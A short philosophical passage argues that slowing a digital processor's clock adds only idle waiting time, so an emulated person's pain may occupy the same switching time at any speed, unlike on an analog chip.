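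If experience occurs only while something in the computer is changing, a fast run and a slow run might contain the same amount of experience even when it is measured in clock time. Suppose a processor's transistors take 0.3 nanoseconds to switch and then wait 0.7 nanoseconds for the next tick. Running the processor at a tenth of its normal clock speed lengthens the wait to 9.7 nanoseconds, but the switching still takes 0.3 nanoseconds. The program takes ten times as long, and all the extra time is waiting. If the emulated person feels nothing during the waits, her pain fills the same amount of clock time at both speeds. This wouldn't apply to an analog chip slowed by larger capacitors, because its voltages would keep changing throughout the longer run.
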